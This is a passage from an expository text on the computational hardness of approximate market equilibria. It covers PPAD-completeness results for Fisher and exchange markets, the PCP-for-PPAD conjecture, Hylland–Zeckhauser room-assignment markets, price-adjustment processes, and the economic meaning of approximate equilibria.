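Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2018 that finding an approximate equilibrium in an exchange market is PPAD-hard for some constant error. According to *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026; first version 2024), that constant was unspecified and extremely small. The paper proves that approximate clearing is PPAD-complete in both Fisher and exchange markets for every constant error below 1/11, or about 9% of supply. In economy A, an error of 1/11 would allow every price ratio from 1.32 to 1.53, so the theorem covers quite rough approximations.

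The proof uses prices to simulate a circuit. Each wire becomes a good, and a high price stands for 1, a low price for 0, and anything between for an undetermined value. A NOT gate can be built from a buyer with a budget of 1 who first buys half a unit of good u and spends the rest on good v. With one unit of v and no other buyers, the price of v must equal the money the buyer has left, which is 0.2 if u costs 1.6 and 0.9 if u costs 0.2. A clearing error of a few percent shifts these prices slightly but does not turn a high price into a low one.

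The circuit also needs a gate with two outputs, at least one of which is always clearly 0 or 1. Deligkas and colleagues build it from two chains of NOT gates. Each chain's output is undetermined for some range of input prices, but the two ranges don't overlap, so no input leaves both outputs undetermined.

A simple conversion extends the result to exchange markets. For example, a buyer with a tenth of all the money in the Fisher market becomes a trader who owns a tenth of every good. If we scale prices so that all goods together cost as much as the total budget, each trader's income equals the original buyer's budget, so the trader makes the same choices and ε is unchanged. In their April 2026 paper on approximately optimal bundles, Deligkas and colleagues raise the limit for Fisher markets from 1/11 to 1/9, even if all buyers have equal budgets. The same conversion extends this limit to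 exchange markets.

### Approximately optimal bundles

If the markets must clear exactly but traders accept slightly worse bundles, the known hardness results are different. For separable piecewise-linear utilities in Fisher markets, Deligkas and colleagues prove that the problem is

- PPAD-hard when δ may shrink like the inverse of a polynomial in the market size,
- PPAD-hard for some constant δ if buyers may not spend money on goods they do not value,
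- PPAD-hard for some constant δ without this restriction, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true.

All three results still hold if the markets only have to clear to within any constant ε below 1/9. However, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for δ = 1/2. It chooses the allocation that maximises the product of the buyers' utilities. With suitable prices, this allocation clears the market and gives every buyer at least half of the best utility they could afford.

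The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns circuits whose outputs feed back into their inputs, so that consistent values form a kind of fixed point. It states that finding values consistent with all but a small constant fraction of the gates is still PPAD-hard. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which some versions of the problem have polynomial-time algorithms.

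Faulty gates correspond to money that buyers spend badly. If δ is 0.1, every buyer can spend 90% of their budget optimally and the rest on anything. A tenth of the money in the market can then move prices arbitrarily and break some gates. Since only a few buyers in the construction want each good, this money can break only a limited fraction of the gates. The conjecture is that the circuit is still hard to solve.

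Deligkas and colleagues also prove a converse. If finding approximately optimal bundles for constant δ is PPAD-hard in a broad class of markets that includes their construction, the conjecture is true. In these markets, budgets are bounded and each buyer wants a bounded number of goods. Such a market can be described by a circuit, and a solution in which a few gates fail can be repaired. The repair first switches buyers with bad bundles to optimal ones, then raises the prices of goods in excess demand, and finally spends leftover money on unsold goods.

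*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in its original, stronger form on 25 September 2026. The proof removes the condition from the third result, although the paper still states its own constant-error theorem conditionally. In the stronger form, the circuit is only slightly longer than the End-of-Line problem it encodes, so if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, as the hypothesis mentioned earlier states, the circuit problem does too.

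Panageas and colleagues study markets for assigning indivisible goods, such as rooms to students. Each of N students gets one unit of artificial money to buy shares in N rooms. A student's shares add up to 1 and are the probabilities of getting each room in a lottery. In an approximate equilibrium, all the probabilities still add up correctly, but a student may overspend by up to ε and may get up to ε less utility than their best affordable lottery would give.

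In these markets, having only irrational equilibria and being hard to approximate are separate problems. If each student assigns at most two different values to the rooms, an exact equilibrium is quick to compute. Yan and Liu showed in 2026 that some markets with five students and the values 0, 1/2 and 1 have only irrational equilibria. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of 1/e, or about 0.37, for any utilities between 0 and 1. Panageas and colleagues had to prove separately that three values make approximation hard. For every fixed middle value, the problem is PPAD-complete for some error proportional to 1/N.

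### Price-adjustment processes

Walras imagined that markets find equilibrium prices by trial and error. This works well in economy A. Suppose good 2 costs 1, and the price of good 1 starts at 1 and changes each period by the excess demand for good 1. The first five prices of good 1 are 1, 1.5, 1.4333, 1.4177 and 1.4148, the last of which is within 0.001 of the equilibrium price, √2.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2010 that no rule for choosing the next prices from the history of prices and excess demands is fast for every market. No such rule can always bring excess demand down to a fraction ε of total supply in a number of periods polynomial in the number of goods and 1/ε. This is true even if all traders have strictly concave utilities and excess demand is a smooth function whose derivatives are below a small constant.

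Like the lower bounds of Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis for black-box algorithms, this theorem holds without any assumption about PPAD. A price-adjustment process uses only the excess demand at the prices it has tried, not the traders' utility functions.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved the stronger result that, even with three goods and a single equilibrium, no function of ε limits the number of periods a process may need to get within ε of the equilibrium prices themselves. For any proposed limit, such as a million periods for ε = 1/100, some market takes longer.

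This can happen with three goods but not with fewer. With two goods, a process can repeatedly halve a price interval that contains an equilibrium, as in the one-dimensional searches described earlier. With three, the sign of excess demand no longer shows which part of the price triangle to keep.

Economy A is also easy because demand for one good rises when the other becomes more expensive. Economists call this property *weak gross substitutes*. Chen and colleagues recount that Codenotti, McCune and Varadarajan found a price-adjustment process that efficiently reaches an approximate equilibrium in every market with this property. *Ascending-Price Algorithms for Unknown Markets* (Bei, Garg and Hoefer, 2015) gives an algorithm for these markets that needs only the total demand for each good at the prices it posts. Its running time is polynomial in log(1/ε), so it grows only polynomially with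 the number of digits of accuracy. Economy B lacks this property because its traders want the two goods together.

Learning in games faces a similar obstacle. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule for adjusting strategies can both meet a few minimal requirements and lead to Nash equilibria in all games.

### Whether approximation keeps the economic meaning

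Economists care about equilibria largely because nobody has a reason to depart from one, and an approximate equilibrium almost keeps this property. In economy A, at the ratio 17/12, the adjusted bundles clear both markets. Neither trader could gain more than about two millionths of their income by buying something else, which would be less than any cost of changing plans.

Another reason to accept approximate clearing is that, if all prices are positive and traders spend their whole income, every approximate equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of the same economy with one small trader added. The new trader owns just enough of each good in excess demand to cover the shortage, and wants the goods in excess supply in the proportions in which they are left over. By Walras's law the shortage and the surplus have the same value, so the new trader can buy the whole surplus.

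In economy A, this trader owns 1/348 of a unit of good 2 and exchanges it for the unsold 1/493 of a unit of good 1. The price ratio 17/12 is then an exact equilibrium. Since nobody knows the supplies in a real economy to within 0.1%, the approximate price fits the data about as well as √2 does.

Deligkas and colleagues consider approximately optimal bundles the more natural of the two relaxations. Buyers only have to accept bundles slightly worse than the best, whereas if the market only almost clears, someone has to deal with the mismatch, for example by destroying part of the supply. If demand exceeds supply, some traders cannot carry out their plans at all, and with a tolerance of 9% the shortage could be serious.

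These arguments support treating an approximate equilibrium as a stable state, but not using it to predict prices. In the apple and bread economy with very little trade, adding a trader who owns only about a kilogram of apples lowers the equilibrium price ratio from 1,000 to 1. A tax model that compares two approximate equilibria could show a large price change that comes mostly from the approximation. Small excess demand does not rule this out, so the modeler also needs evidence that excess demand reacts strongly to prices.

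For estimates of real economies, there is a good argument that an exact equilibrium would be no more reliable here. If a kilogram of apples changes the price ratio by a factor of 1,000, a small mistake in the data could do the same. The argument doesn't apply when the input is exact, as in the economies that encode PosSLP. Their prices determine the answer to a definite question about whole numbers, so a wrong answer can't be blamed on errors in the data.

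Simple stochastic games are another case where the input is exact, and the fixed point is used only to find a probability. Suppose a token reaches its goal with probability 1/1,000 in each turn and otherwise stays where it is. The probability that it ever reaches the goal is the fixed point of the earlier map (1 − c)x + c with c = 1/1,000, which is 1. The point 0 is nearly fixed, since the map moves it by only 1/1,000, but it would mean that the token never reaches the goal. In a market, an approximate answer can be acceptable because the traders' regret is small, but that reason doesn't apply here.
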